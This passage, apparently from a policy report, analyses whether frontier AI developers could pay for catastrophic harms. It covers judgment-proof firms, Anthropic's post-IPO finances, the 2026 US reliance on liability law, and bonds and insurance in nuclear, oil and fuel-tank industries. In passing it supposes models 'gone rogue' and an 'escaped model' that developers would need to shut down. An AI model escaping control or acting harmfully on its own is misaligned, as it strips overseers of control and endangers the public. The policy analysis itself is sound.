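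This is a good reason not to base a rule on the word alone. The argument about waiting still holds, because it requires only an estimate of the loss that would remain after any repairs. In the example, the developer should wait if that loss is more than 90 and deploy if it is less. Unrecoverable harm also differs in kind from harm that is very expensive to repair, because nobody is left to do the repairs.

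The objection that delay can also destroy options is harder to answer. Sunstein points out that regulators often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". A country that burns less coal may build more nuclear power stations, which carry their own permanent risks, and it can't recover the money spent on cutting emissions. If AI would speed up the discovery of a treatment, some patients will die because of a delay, and their deaths are as irreversible and uncompensable as any in the table.

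Delay can also leave people exposed to danger. Gan distinguishes the risk of running existing models from the risk of training stronger ones. A pause stops the risk from training for as long as it lasts, but the risk from existing models continues. A rival, possibly a less careful one, may also catch up, which the AI Futures Project estimates would take about a year if the leading developers stopped. In the extreme case, Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would survive but never develop the technology it could have had. A one-year pause is far from that, though a ban that no later government could lift would be closer.

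Suppose that, in the earlier example, waiting carries a 4% chance of a permanent loss of 150 because a reckless rival takes the lead, and that deploying now would avoid this. The expected value of waiting falls from 9 to about 2.6, which is less than the 3 from deploying now. To justify waiting, a developer therefore has to show that the delay will teach it something and is unlikely to cause a disaster of its own. If a developer cites a rival as its reason to hurry, it has to show that deploying first would make the rival less dangerous.

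## Developers that cannot pay for the harm they might cause

The developer deciding whether to wait counted the whole loss of 150 as its own, but a company can lose only what it has. If the developer had assets of 15, deploying at once would be worth 16.5 to it, the same as if the harm itself were capped at 15. Waiting would be worth only 9, so it would deploy, even though the danger to everyone else would be unchanged.

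A developer is judgment-proof when it can't pay the damages a court could award. The threat of damages then only partly deters it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) applies the term to anyone whose assets are worth less than the harm they might cause, however rich they are.

### Shavell's model

A firm in Shavell's model chooses a level of care, x, measured by what the care costs. More care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). An accident does harm H, and the firm has assets A. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

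x + p(x) × H

Under strict liability, a firm must pay for any harm it causes, whether or not it was careless. But it can't pay more than it has, so it minimises a different sum:

x + p(x) × (the smaller of H and A)

Suppose an accident would cause 1,000 in harm, the firm has 100 in assets, and a precaution costing 5 would cut the probability of an accident from 2% to 1%.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Gain |
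|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to society | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected payment by the firm | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Society gains 10 for a cost of 5 and would want the precaution. The firm gains only 1, so it declines.

A firm with assets of more than 500 would take this precaution, even though it couldn't pay for the accident in full, but it would still spend too little on care. If every further 5 spent on care halved the probability again, the best amount for society would be about 7.4. A firm with assets of 500 would spend about 2.4, and one with less than about 360 would spend nothing. Shavell proves more generally that, under strict liability, firms with very few assets take no care, and that above some level of assets, care rises with assets.

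Under the law of negligence, by contrast, a firm pays only if it took less care than it should have. If the court expects the precaution, a firm that takes it owes nothing after an accident. The firm therefore compares the precaution's cost of 5 with 2% of its assets, and takes the precaution if its assets exceed 250. Shavell concluded that judgment-proof firms are a smaller problem under negligence, although the firm with assets of 100 would still not take the precaution.

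This comparison assumes that care takes effort but not money. If care costs money, strict liability can produce more care than negligence, according to *On the Judgment Proof Problem*. A firm that would go bankrupt after an accident would lose the money it spent on safety anyway, so care is slightly cheaper for it. In the example, the discount is only 0.05 because an accident is so unlikely, and it hardly matters for rare catastrophes.

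### Too much risky business

Liability should also discourage firms from entering a business whose risks outweigh its benefits. Suppose the firm earns 12 before spending on care or damages. Even with the precaution, care and expected harm together cost society 15, so the firm should close. But without the precaution, it expects to pay only 2 in damages and make a profit of 10.

If a regulator required the precaution, the firm would spend 5 on care and expect to pay damages of 1, so it would still make 6 and stay in business. Safety rules can make a firm careful, but they don't charge it for the risk that remains. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million, which might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage because it would never have to pay for most of it.

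Limited liability means that shareholders can normally lose only what they have invested, so A includes the company's wealth but not theirs. A rich parent company can exploit this by putting dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make the parent pay, which Shavell thinks can reduce risk if the parent can control what the subsidiary does. He also considers requiring a minimum level of assets, though this would shut out some firms that could afford the expected harm but not the worst case. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares this requirement with another remedy, compulsory insurance.

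The best-known evidence that companies move hazardous work to escape liability comes from *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), by the economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins. They focused on harms such as cancers that appear many years after workers are exposed to a dangerous substance, by which time a small employer may have closed and paid out its profits. They found that small firms multiplied faster in more hazardous American industries between 1967 and 1980, and estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the economy by about 20%.

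That estimate is indirect, because Ringleb and Wiggins inferred the motive from a pattern across industries. Hazardous industries might have gained small firms for other reasons, such as new safety regulation or a general move towards contracting out. In 1998 the law professor James White searched the accounts of large public companies for signs that they were making themselves judgment-proof, and found little evidence of it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, nevertheless counts Ringleb and Wiggins's 1990 study, along with later work on oil and gas drilling, as strong evidence that the effect is real.

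A frontier developer can't easily avoid liability by operating through a small company with few assets, because training a frontier model takes billions of dollars. But a small company can retrain a model whose weights are public and sell the result, and it may have almost no assets for victims to claim.

### How much a developer could pay

Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its filings show a frontier developer's finances in unusual detail. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, based on the October prospectus, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the money in hand at $131 billion. According to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026), Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only companies other than banks that held more cash at the end of June.

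The share sale roughly doubled Anthropic's funds, to about $245 billion before fees and recent spending. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, calculated that the company could raise up to $118 billion, including $26 billion from partners such as Google and Nvidia. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that both parts of the sale had closed and that the banks had used their full option to buy extra shares.

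| Harm | Loss | Share that $245 billion would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Trout's test case | $20 billion | All |
| Damage on the scale of Hurricane Katrina | $125 billion | All |
| Attack that kills 50,000 | $500 billion | 49% |
| Pandemic with a million deaths | $10 trillion | 2% |
| Pandemic as costly to the US as Covid-19 | $16 trillion | 1.5% |

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) is the source of the figures for Katrina and Covid-19. It argued that no AI company could probably pay for disasters of this size. A year later, Anthropic could pay for a disaster as costly as Katrina and have about half its money left, but Friedman's claim still holds for the pandemics.

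The table overstates what Anthropic could pay victims, because they would have to share its money with other creditors. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that by early November the company had purchase commitments and signed leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. Tully found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of the $630 billion in contracts listed in the October prospectus. In an American bankruptcy, lenders with collateral are paid from it first, and accident victims generally rank alongside suppliers. Suppose a court awarded victims $500 billion, suppliers claimed $200 billion for broken contracts, and the company had $245 billion and no secured debts. Each creditor would get 35 cents on the dollar, so the victims would get $175 billion.

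Anthropic could also raise money against its future profits. Investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion in November, or about $1.255 trillion without its cash. If the business kept that value after the attack, the company could sell new shares, pay the whole $500 billion and survive. But customers might leave a developer whose model had helped to kill 50,000 people, and governments might shut it down. If the business lost 90% of its value, the company would be worth about $370 billion, including its cash, and some victims' claims would go unpaid even if no other creditors made claims. The most Anthropic could pay is therefore somewhere between a few hundred billion dollars and $1.5 trillion, and the disaster would push that limit towards the lower end.

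Insurance would not greatly raise the amount of harm a developer could pay for. Trout estimates that even the most heavily insured companies carry at most $20 billion of cover. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe.

Other developers differ greatly in how much harm they could pay for. Trout found in mid-2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets and annual revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Mistral, a French developer, then had annual revenue of about $30 million, and Cohere, a Canadian one, about $100 million. Alphabet could pay out of one year's revenue for a harm many times larger than one that would bankrupt Mistral or Cohere.

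### A company with a lot to lose

Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, asked whether developers could survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion. The four giants clearly could, and many of the start-ups probably couldn't. OpenAI's and Anthropic's survival depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, would now easily survive such a liability.

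Trout chose $20 billion because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover, and took no view on how much harm AI might do. The test therefore shows whether insurance would give a developer much more to lose, but not whether developers could pay damages for a pandemic.

Trout concludes more broadly that a shortage of assets is probably not the main problem with developers' incentives, reversing a position from earlier work. Shavell's model includes only the money a firm has today. A real company also stands to lose its future profits, and its executives care about things other than money. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. Trout is more worried about the race for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that costs one company money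 but benefits all its rivals.

The argument that the fear of losing customers makes companies careful is persuasive for harms of moderate size. If an accident did $20 billion of damage and frightened away enough customers to halve the value of a $1.5 trillion company, the shareholders would lose $750 billion, far more than any court would award the victims. Owners who expect that reaction have a strong reason to be careful, even if the law is weak.

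But a company can lose its value only once. Suppose a $1.5 trillion developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster that does $10 trillion of harm and leaves its shares worthless. It is considering two precautions, each costing $1 billion. One would halve the probability of the disaster. The other would leave the probability unchanged but reduce the harm to $2 trillion, perhaps by helping the developer shut down an escaped model faster.

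| Precaution costing $1 billion | Expected gain to society | Expected gain to shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the probability | $5 billion | $0.75 billion |
| Reduce the harm to $2 trillion | $8 billion | Nothing |

Shareholders who cared only about money would refuse both precautions. The second is worth more to society because it would make the disaster smaller, but shareholders would lose their whole investment either way and bear none of the harm beyond it. A higher valuation gives them more reason to pay for the first precaution, and they would just break even on it if the company were worth $2 trillion. It gives them no reason to pay for the second unless the company is worth more than the smaller disaster would cost.

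Owners have a reason to be careful while their shares are valuable, but that value can also disappear before any accident. Williams points out that Anthropic may struggle to meet its commitments if its revenue grows too slowly, and Rijo reports that the company made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. If a developer's shares were nearly worthless, its owners would have little to lose from a hasty release and a lot to gain if it succeeded. The owners of the example bank were in the same position when they had only 8 at stake and could gamble with their depositors' money.

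The people who run these companies would also die in an extinction, which gives them a reason for caution that doesn't depend on assets. That may not be enough, because a purely selfish executive would consider only their own death and ignore everyone else's. Even an executive who cares about others may press ahead, believing that a rival will take the risk anyway. Friedman quotes Musk as saying that he held back on AI and humanoid robots because he didn't want to make *Terminator* real, then decided that they were coming whether or not he took part.

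### The American turn to liability in 2026

The limits of liability became a practical question in autumn 2026, when the Trump administration chose to rely on it. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. President Trump rejected new safeguards and said the Justice Department should intervene if models got out of hand. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, a new federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force told developers that they must report incidents at once and repair the harm, but it did not specify the consequences of failing to do so.

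There is a reasonable case for making developers pay for the harm they cause. Courts do not have to predict how a model will fail, and a developer that expects to pay can choose its own precautions, which it probably understands better than a regulator does. The large developers have enough money to cover a two-day outage or a $20 billion accident.

Legal experts doubt that current law can handle even those cases. Eastland reports that cybersecurity and product liability law may be too weak to hold anyone accountable for what AI agents do. Courts have few precedents on how careful a developer must be, or on how to divide blame between the company that built a model and the customer who instructed it. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, said it "remains unsettled" whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm. Anthropic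 told investors it doesn't know whether the liability limits in its contracts will hold up, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*.

This uncertainty weakens deterrence even for companies that can pay. Suppose the firm in Shavell's example had assets of 1,000, enough to cover the whole harm, but expected courts to hold it liable only 40% of the time. The precaution would cost 5 but save only 0.4 × 10 = 4 in expected damages, so the firm would not take it. A firm with assets of 100 would save only 0.4. If the law were clearer, the first firm might take the precaution, but the second still would not, because it has too little to lose. Punitive damages would not change either firm's decision, because ordinary damages would already take everything each firm owns.

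If the Justice Department stepped in, as Trump suggested, it might deter people whom the threat of damages can't. Shavell thought the fear of prison could deter those who would take a risk if they could lose only their assets. A prison sentence doesn't depend on whether a company can pay, but prosecutors must first identify a law that the developer has broken, and it is far from clear which law that would be when a model causes harm on its own.

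## Bonds and compulsory insurance in hazardous industries

Small oil drillers, mine owners and petrol stations can also do more damage than they could pay for, and governments have decades of experience with them. Governments usually require financial assurance, which means that a firm must prove, before it starts work, that money exists to pay for any harm or for the eventual clean-up. The proof can take several forms, and the form determines whose money is at risk and therefore who has a reason to watch the firm.

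### Four forms of assurance

With a surety bond, a third party, usually an insurance company, promises to pay up to a fixed sum if the firm fails to meet an obligation, such as plugging an old oil well. The firm still owes the money, as the insurance broker AssuredPartners points out in *What New Mexico's Plugging and Abandonment Bonding Proposal Could Mean for Operators*, so the surety tries to recover from the firm whatever it pays out. The surety wants customers who will never make it pay, so it checks their finances before signing and often demands collateral. In *Direct Testimony of Trevor Gilstrap* (2025), Gilstrap, who opposed higher well bonds in New Mexico, put the collateral at 50 to 100% of the bond and the annual premium at 2.5 to 3.5%.

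The collateral gives the firm a reason to stay and do the work. Plugging an average well on federal land and restoring the site costs $71,000, according to a government estimate cited by the campaign group Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026). An operator that abandons such a well saves $61,000 if it has posted $10,000 in collateral, but nothing if it has posted the full $71,000.

A firm can instead pay into a trust fund that it can't spend on anything else. American reactor owners save this way for dismantling their plants. The fund doesn't depend on an outside guarantor staying solvent, but if it takes thirty years to fill, it will hold very little if the firm fails in year three. The trustee has none of its own money at stake, so the regulator has to do the monitoring.

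A parent company's guarantee is usually the cheapest option. It stops the parent from avoiding liability by putting dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets, and the parent can control what the subsidiary does. But both companies are often in the same trade, so a collapse in the price of coal, for example, could ruin both.

Insurance differs from the other three because the insurer takes over the loss, which can make the firm less careful. The firm in Shavell's example had assets of 100, could do harm of 1,000, and refused to spend 5 on halving a 2% chance of an accident. If the law made it insure the full 1,000, an insurer that could check for the precaution would charge 10 with it and 20 without it, ignoring overheads, so the firm would spend 5 to save 10. An insurer that couldn't check would charge the same either way, and the firm would be even less careful than before because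 it would no longer risk its own 100.

The amount of cover matters too. If the law required only 300 of cover, the precaution would save the firm 3 in premiums and 1 in its own expected losses, and the firm would still refuse it.

| Form | Who pays if the firm can't | Who has a reason to watch the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Surety bond | The surety, up to the bond | The surety, mostly before it signs |
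| Trust fund | The fund, up to what it holds | The regulator |
| Parent guarantee | The parent, if it is solvent | The parent |
| Insurance | The insurer, up to the limit | The insurer, for as long as the policy lasts |

Insurers don't always use their position well. Trout mentions cases in which they underpriced coverage to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking that protected policyholders from lawsuits without making anyone safer.

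### Nuclear insurance in layers

The most elaborate American scheme covers nuclear power stations. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when few people expected anyone to build commercial reactors without a limit on liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describe how the scheme works today.

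| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million each | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5% | The same owners, up to $7.9 million each | $0.75 billion |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No set amount |

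Each site must carry the most liability insurance commercially available, now $500 million. The average site paid about $1.5 million for this in 2025, or 0.3% of the cover. The second layer costs nothing until an accident does more than $500 million of damage to the public. The owners of all large reactors then share the excess equally, wherever the accident happened. If a court finds that both layers together may not be enough, the owners also pay the surcharge.

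No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so the industry would pay about $2.3 billion annually and take nearly seven years to pay in full. Once payments exceed 15% of the fund, a federal court must approve a plan that ranks the claims. In return for the cap, owners accept liability for all damage to the public and give up most of their legal defences after a severe release, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless.

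Above the cap, the Act sets out how Congress would consider further compensation, but not where the money would come from. An accident as costly as Fukushima, where damages have passed $90 billion, would leave Congress to deal with more than four-fifths of the bill. Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy because owners don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents they could cause. Supporters reply that victims get money more quickly and surely than they would through ordinary lawsuits.

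Supporters can point to Three Mile Island, the accident that produced the most claims. Within days, insurance adjusters were advancing living expenses to evacuated families, and insurers eventually paid about $71 million, roughly half of the $140 million of cover then available. No accident has reached the second layer of cover, so the promise of 95 reactor owners to pay has not been tested.

The scheme gives an individual owner little reason to be careful. If an accident did $10 billion of damage, the insurers would pay $500 million and reactor owners would split the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. The company that caused the accident would pay the same rate as every other owner, or 1% of the harm for each reactor it owned. The company would also lose its plant, but the plant is insured too.

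The scheme does give every owner a reason to worry about the others. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how they act on it. Utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to the plants themselves. Its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and to the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. American Nuclear Insurers also sends engineers to inspect plants and shares their findings with customers. Trout thinks it does this partly because it has no competitors who could copy the advice without paying for it. Trout considers these arrangements a success and recommends a similar scheme for AI developers. But NRC inspectors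 were visiting the same plants throughout, so it is hard to tell how much of the industry's improvement came from its insurers.

### Leaking fuel tanks in Michigan

Better evidence on insurers comes from petrol stations. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency required owners of underground fuel tanks to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak, from a private insurer or a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds financed mainly through fuel taxes. Owners in such schemes typically paid about $100 a year for each tank, whether the tank was new fibreglass or rusting steel.

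By the mid-1990s claims had made the Michigan and Illinois funds insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, used this difference to test whether private insurance prevents leaks, drawing on records of about 236,000 tanks in three states.

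Private insurers set premiums according to risk. One charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost at most $3,000 extra and would save its owner more than $5,300 in premiums over thirty years, in present value at the time of purchase.

| State | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1996–2003 | Fall |
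|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because new federal standards forced owners to replace old tanks. But the rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 facilities in Michigan than in Illinois. Yin and colleagues estimate from this difference that private insurance prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

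That estimate assumes that Michigan's rate would otherwise have fallen by the same number of leaks per 100 facilities as Illinois's. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it may have had more room to improve. If its rate would have fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks, which is a smaller effect but still a large one for a change in who sells the insurance.

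Station closures don't seem to explain the result, since the share of facilities still in use fell by almost the same amount in Michigan and Illinois. A more serious concern is that privately insured owners may have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down. Yin and colleagues have no direct data on this but think it unlikely. An owner who failed to report a leak faced a fine of $11,000 a day, and would probably be caught when an inspector examined the old tank or a buyer tested the soil.

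Fines and safety rules alone may not have achieved as much. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail*, argue that small firms often ignore rules and can escape fines by going bankrupt. An insurance premium is harder to escape because firms must pay it before anything leaks.

### Bonds for oil wells in Texas

A 2001 Texas law extended a bond requirement to all oil and gas producers, taking effect as each firm renewed its annual licence from March 2002. The state had assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose when to comply. This made the rollout close to an experiment, because researchers could compare firms that had to post a bond with those that did not yet have to. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used it to study how producers behaved once they could avoid less liability through bankruptcy.

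Four-fifths of the producers had revenue of less than about $1.05 million a year. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow”* shows that, among firms that had been producing since before 1997, 28% of the smallest fifth left the industry in the year the requirement took effect, up from 17% the year before. The figure for the largest fifth stayed at 7%.

After the change, departing producers abandoned about 3 unplugged wells a month, down from about 16. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23%, and blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled, fell by 69% relative to the amount of drilling. Large firms' violations hardly changed, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

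The environmental results are less certain than the results on firms leaving, because they compare Texas before and after the law and don't use the staggered renewal dates. The blowout figures cover the whole state, so they can't show which firms improved. Boomhower therefore also used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison. In that comparison, the fall in abandoned wells held up well, and the estimated fall in blowouts shrank to 51%.

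A producer with 50 wells could cover all of them with a single $50,000 bond, or $1,000 per well, which was far less than the cost of plugging a well. The bonds probably worked mainly because insurers examined each driller's finances and safety record to set the price. Many of the firms with the worst records left the market, and most of their production passed to larger firms with better records.

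Some of the firms that left may have been worth keeping. A surety has overheads and demands collateral, so a bond can cost a small producer more than the harm the producer is likely to do. Gilstrap similarly complained that New Mexico's proposals were unaffordable for most small and midsize operators. But the production that Texas lost altogether was already expensive, and Boomhower thinks its cost to society may have exceeded its benefits.

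Producers can also get rid of their obligations by selling old wells to firms that will never be able to plug them. *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, NBER, 2026) tracks hundreds of thousands of wells in Texas and three other states from 1992 to 2023. About 8% changed hands in a typical year. Idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely than others to have been plugged five years later, and small buyers had the worst record. Small firms may be able to run old wells more cheaply, which is a legitimate reason to sell to them, but it doesn't explain why they so often leave wells unplugged once production stops.

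### Bonds that fell short

When a regulator sets a bond too low, the public finds out only after the firm is gone. The owner of the Summitville gold mine in Colorado went bankrupt in 1992 and left water contaminated with cyanide and metals. The state held a bond of less than $10 million, but the clean-up has cost well over $150 million.

States often let financially strong coal companies "self-bond", which meant promising to restore the land, backed only by their own finances, instead of buying a bond. In 2015 and 2016 Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody, three of the largest American producers, went bankrupt with more than $2 billion of these promises outstanding. The public largely avoided paying because the companies reorganised and kept mining, and Peabody replaced its self-bonds with surety bonds. But a self-bond has value only while the company is financially healthy, and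 the fall in coal prices hurt all three companies at once.

Onshore oil wells have a milder version of the Summitville problem. *Managing Environmental Liability* found that in 11 of 13 states, bonds didn't cover the actual cost of plugging the average abandoned well. Congress provided $4.7 billion in 2021 to clean up such wells. Some states have since raised their bond requirements, and Utah now requires more from companies with many low-producing wells, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026). The federal government, by contrast, proposed in June 2026 to relax a bond requirement that the Biden administration had raised, according to Stevenson's *Interior announces eased requirements for public lands oil drilling* (2026).

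The gap is much larger offshore, where companies must eventually remove their platforms and plug the wells beneath them. *Decommissioning Responsibility and Liability in the Gulf of Mexico* (Noe, 2024) cites official estimates that the government held about $3.5 billion in bonds, or 5 to 9% of the $40 billion to $70 billion this future work would cost. Since 2009, 37 offshore companies had gone bankrupt.

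These figures overstate the risk to taxpayers, because former owners remain liable for structures they owned. When Fieldwood Energy went bankrupt in 2020 with about $9 billion of this work to do, its partners and the former owners took on nearly all of it. Cox, which failed in 2023 owing about $6 billion, was solely responsible for more sites, and Noe expected the public to pay much of the cost of those sites.

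Regulators disagree about how far to rely on former owners. Under a 2024 rule, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management considers only the finances and oil reserves of a site's current owners when deciding whether to demand more than the basic bond. That rule called for about $6.9 billion of extra assurance, about $6 billion of it from small businesses, according to Offshore's *US Interior Department announces ‘rollback’ of supplemental financial assurance rule* (2026). In March 2026 the bureau proposed a replacement, open for comment until May, that would again give weight to former owners' finances. The law firm Jones Walker estimates that this would cut the required assurance by $6.2 billion. An industry coalition including IPAA (2026), an association of independent oil producers, argued that existing law protects taxpayers from almost all of these costs.

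The industry's argument is strong for platforms that once belonged to a company like Exxon, but weak for sites like Cox's, which have no solvent former owner. Relying on former owners also changes who monitors the firm. A company that sold a platform fifteen years ago may still pay for its removal, but has little control over how the present owner runs it unless the seller insisted on security when it sold.

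The government expects its proposal to save companies $484 million a year. If nearly all of that is the price of the $6.2 billion of assurance, the cover costs almost 8% a year, compared with 0.3% for nuclear liability insurance. The difference makes sense because a nuclear accident is unlikely, while every platform must eventually be dismantled, and the guarantor's risk is that the owner will be insolvent by then.

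### Deepwater Horizon

The cost of removing a platform is fairly predictable, unlike the cost of a major accident. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers, and oil flowed from BP's well for 87 days. At the time, American law made offshore operators liable for the full cost of cleanup but capped their liability for other damages at $75 million. No operator had to prove that it could pay more than $150 million.

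By 2018 BP put its total costs at about $65 billion. Much of this was for clean-up and fines, which the $75 million cap didn't cover. But BP agreed to pay up to $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources alone, more than a hundred times the cap.

Victims got far more than the cap because BP waived it and was rich enough to pay. The company was worth about $180 billion before the spill, and within two months it agreed, under pressure from the White House, to put $20 billion into a fund for claims. A court later found BP grossly negligent, which would have removed the cap anyway. If a small operator had drilled the same well, lifting the cap would have achieved little, because the operator would not have had the money to pay.

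The United States has since raised the cap to about $168 million in 2023 to account for inflation. After the spill, the government also put the officials who lease the seabed and those who enforce safety rules in separate bureaus. In July 2026 it merged the two bureaus again, which Democrats and environmentalists say reverses a key reform (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

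### Rockets and the maximum probable loss

The American rules for space launches deliberately don't require insurance against the worst case. A company that wants to launch a rocket must insure against claims from the public up to the "maximum probable loss", which the Federal Aviation Administration calculates for each licence. This is the largest loss with at least a one in ten million chance of occurring. For damage to government property, the threshold is one in 100,000. The required cover for public claims can't exceed $500 million, however large the calculated loss.

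A rocket that fell on a crowded stadium could do much more damage than that. Under a scheme that Congress created in 1988 and has had to renew several times, the government can pay up to another $1.5 billion, adjusted for inflation, if Congress approves the money. The company is liable for any claims beyond that, and might not be able to pay them.

The threshold is much stricter than the Basel standard. With 200 launches a year, and leaving aside the $500 million limit, a loss should exceed the cover no more than about once in 50,000 years. Analysts can attempt this calculation because they know a rocket's trajectory, roughly how often rockets fail and how many people live underneath. People disagree about the chance of AI disasters that might be thousands of times more likely than this threshold, so a maximum probable loss for AI would depend almost entirely on whose estimates the regulator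 chose.

### When assurance works

Fuel-tank insurance worked in conditions that few hazards offer. Leaks were common, and a typical one cost a known and modest sum to clean up, about $125,000. Even in 2010 the United States had about 6,300 new leaks, so insurers could see which tanks failed and charge accordingly. Nuclear insurers have very few claims to learn from, so they rely on engineering models and inspections. That can work when engineers understand the machine, but it gives insurers much less chance to discover that their prices are wrong.

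The guarantor also has to be able to pay after the event it covers. Two state tank funds ran out of money, and the coal companies' self-bonds were worth least when the public needed them. A guarantor's money therefore shouldn't depend on the fortunes of the industry it covers. The owners of American reactors might be unable to pay if an accident led the government to shut down every plant, since they would owe their retrospective premiums just as their income stopped.

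The assurance must be at least as large as the harm to pay for it in full. A much smaller assurance can still change behaviour, as the Texas bonds did, because a surety with even a little money at risk will turn away the worst firms. But a guarantor, like the shareholders of a developer that a disaster would bankrupt, has no financial reason to reduce losses beyond its own limit. American Nuclear Insurers would lose the same $500 million whether an accident did $1 billion of damage or $100 billion.

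## Insurance, catastrophe bonds and mutual funds for AI developers

American companies that might injure someone or damage property usually buy commercial general liability insurance, and most insurers write it on standard forms from the data company Verisk. Verisk's first exclusions for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the trade newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence, one form removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", such as libel, that arises from generative AI. A second removes cover for harm from a company's products and completed work when it arises from generative AI. The forms are optional, but the law firm Jones Day (2026) warned policyholders that many insurers might use them.

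Some insurers want broader exclusions. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that Berkley's exclusion would bar claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even if a product merely contains it. AIG also asked for permission to exclude AI claims, but told the Illinois regulator that it had no plans to do so yet. Presenters quoted in Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* had seen state regulators approve over 41% of filings for such exclusions and reject less than 1%.

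*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes four policies to rebuild the market. It is hard to tell how far insurers have retreated. A founder of Testudo, a start-up that sells AI cover and benefits when other insurers exclude it, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt Verisk's generative AI exclusions immediately (Big "I", *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) suggests that some insurers may charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them. The head of the insurance broker Marsh thinks a broad exclusion would cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create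 Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

Insurers still carry a lot of AI risk in older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in such "silent" cover as of March 2026. The insurer Allianz Commercial warns that confirmed AI claims therefore understate the exposure (Rosanes, 2026, *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*). Courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, so insurers may have to pay for risks they never priced.

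Trout points out that ordinary insurance policies already exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and cap the payout on any one claim. The economy was therefore largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe even before the new exclusions.

### How much insurers could pay

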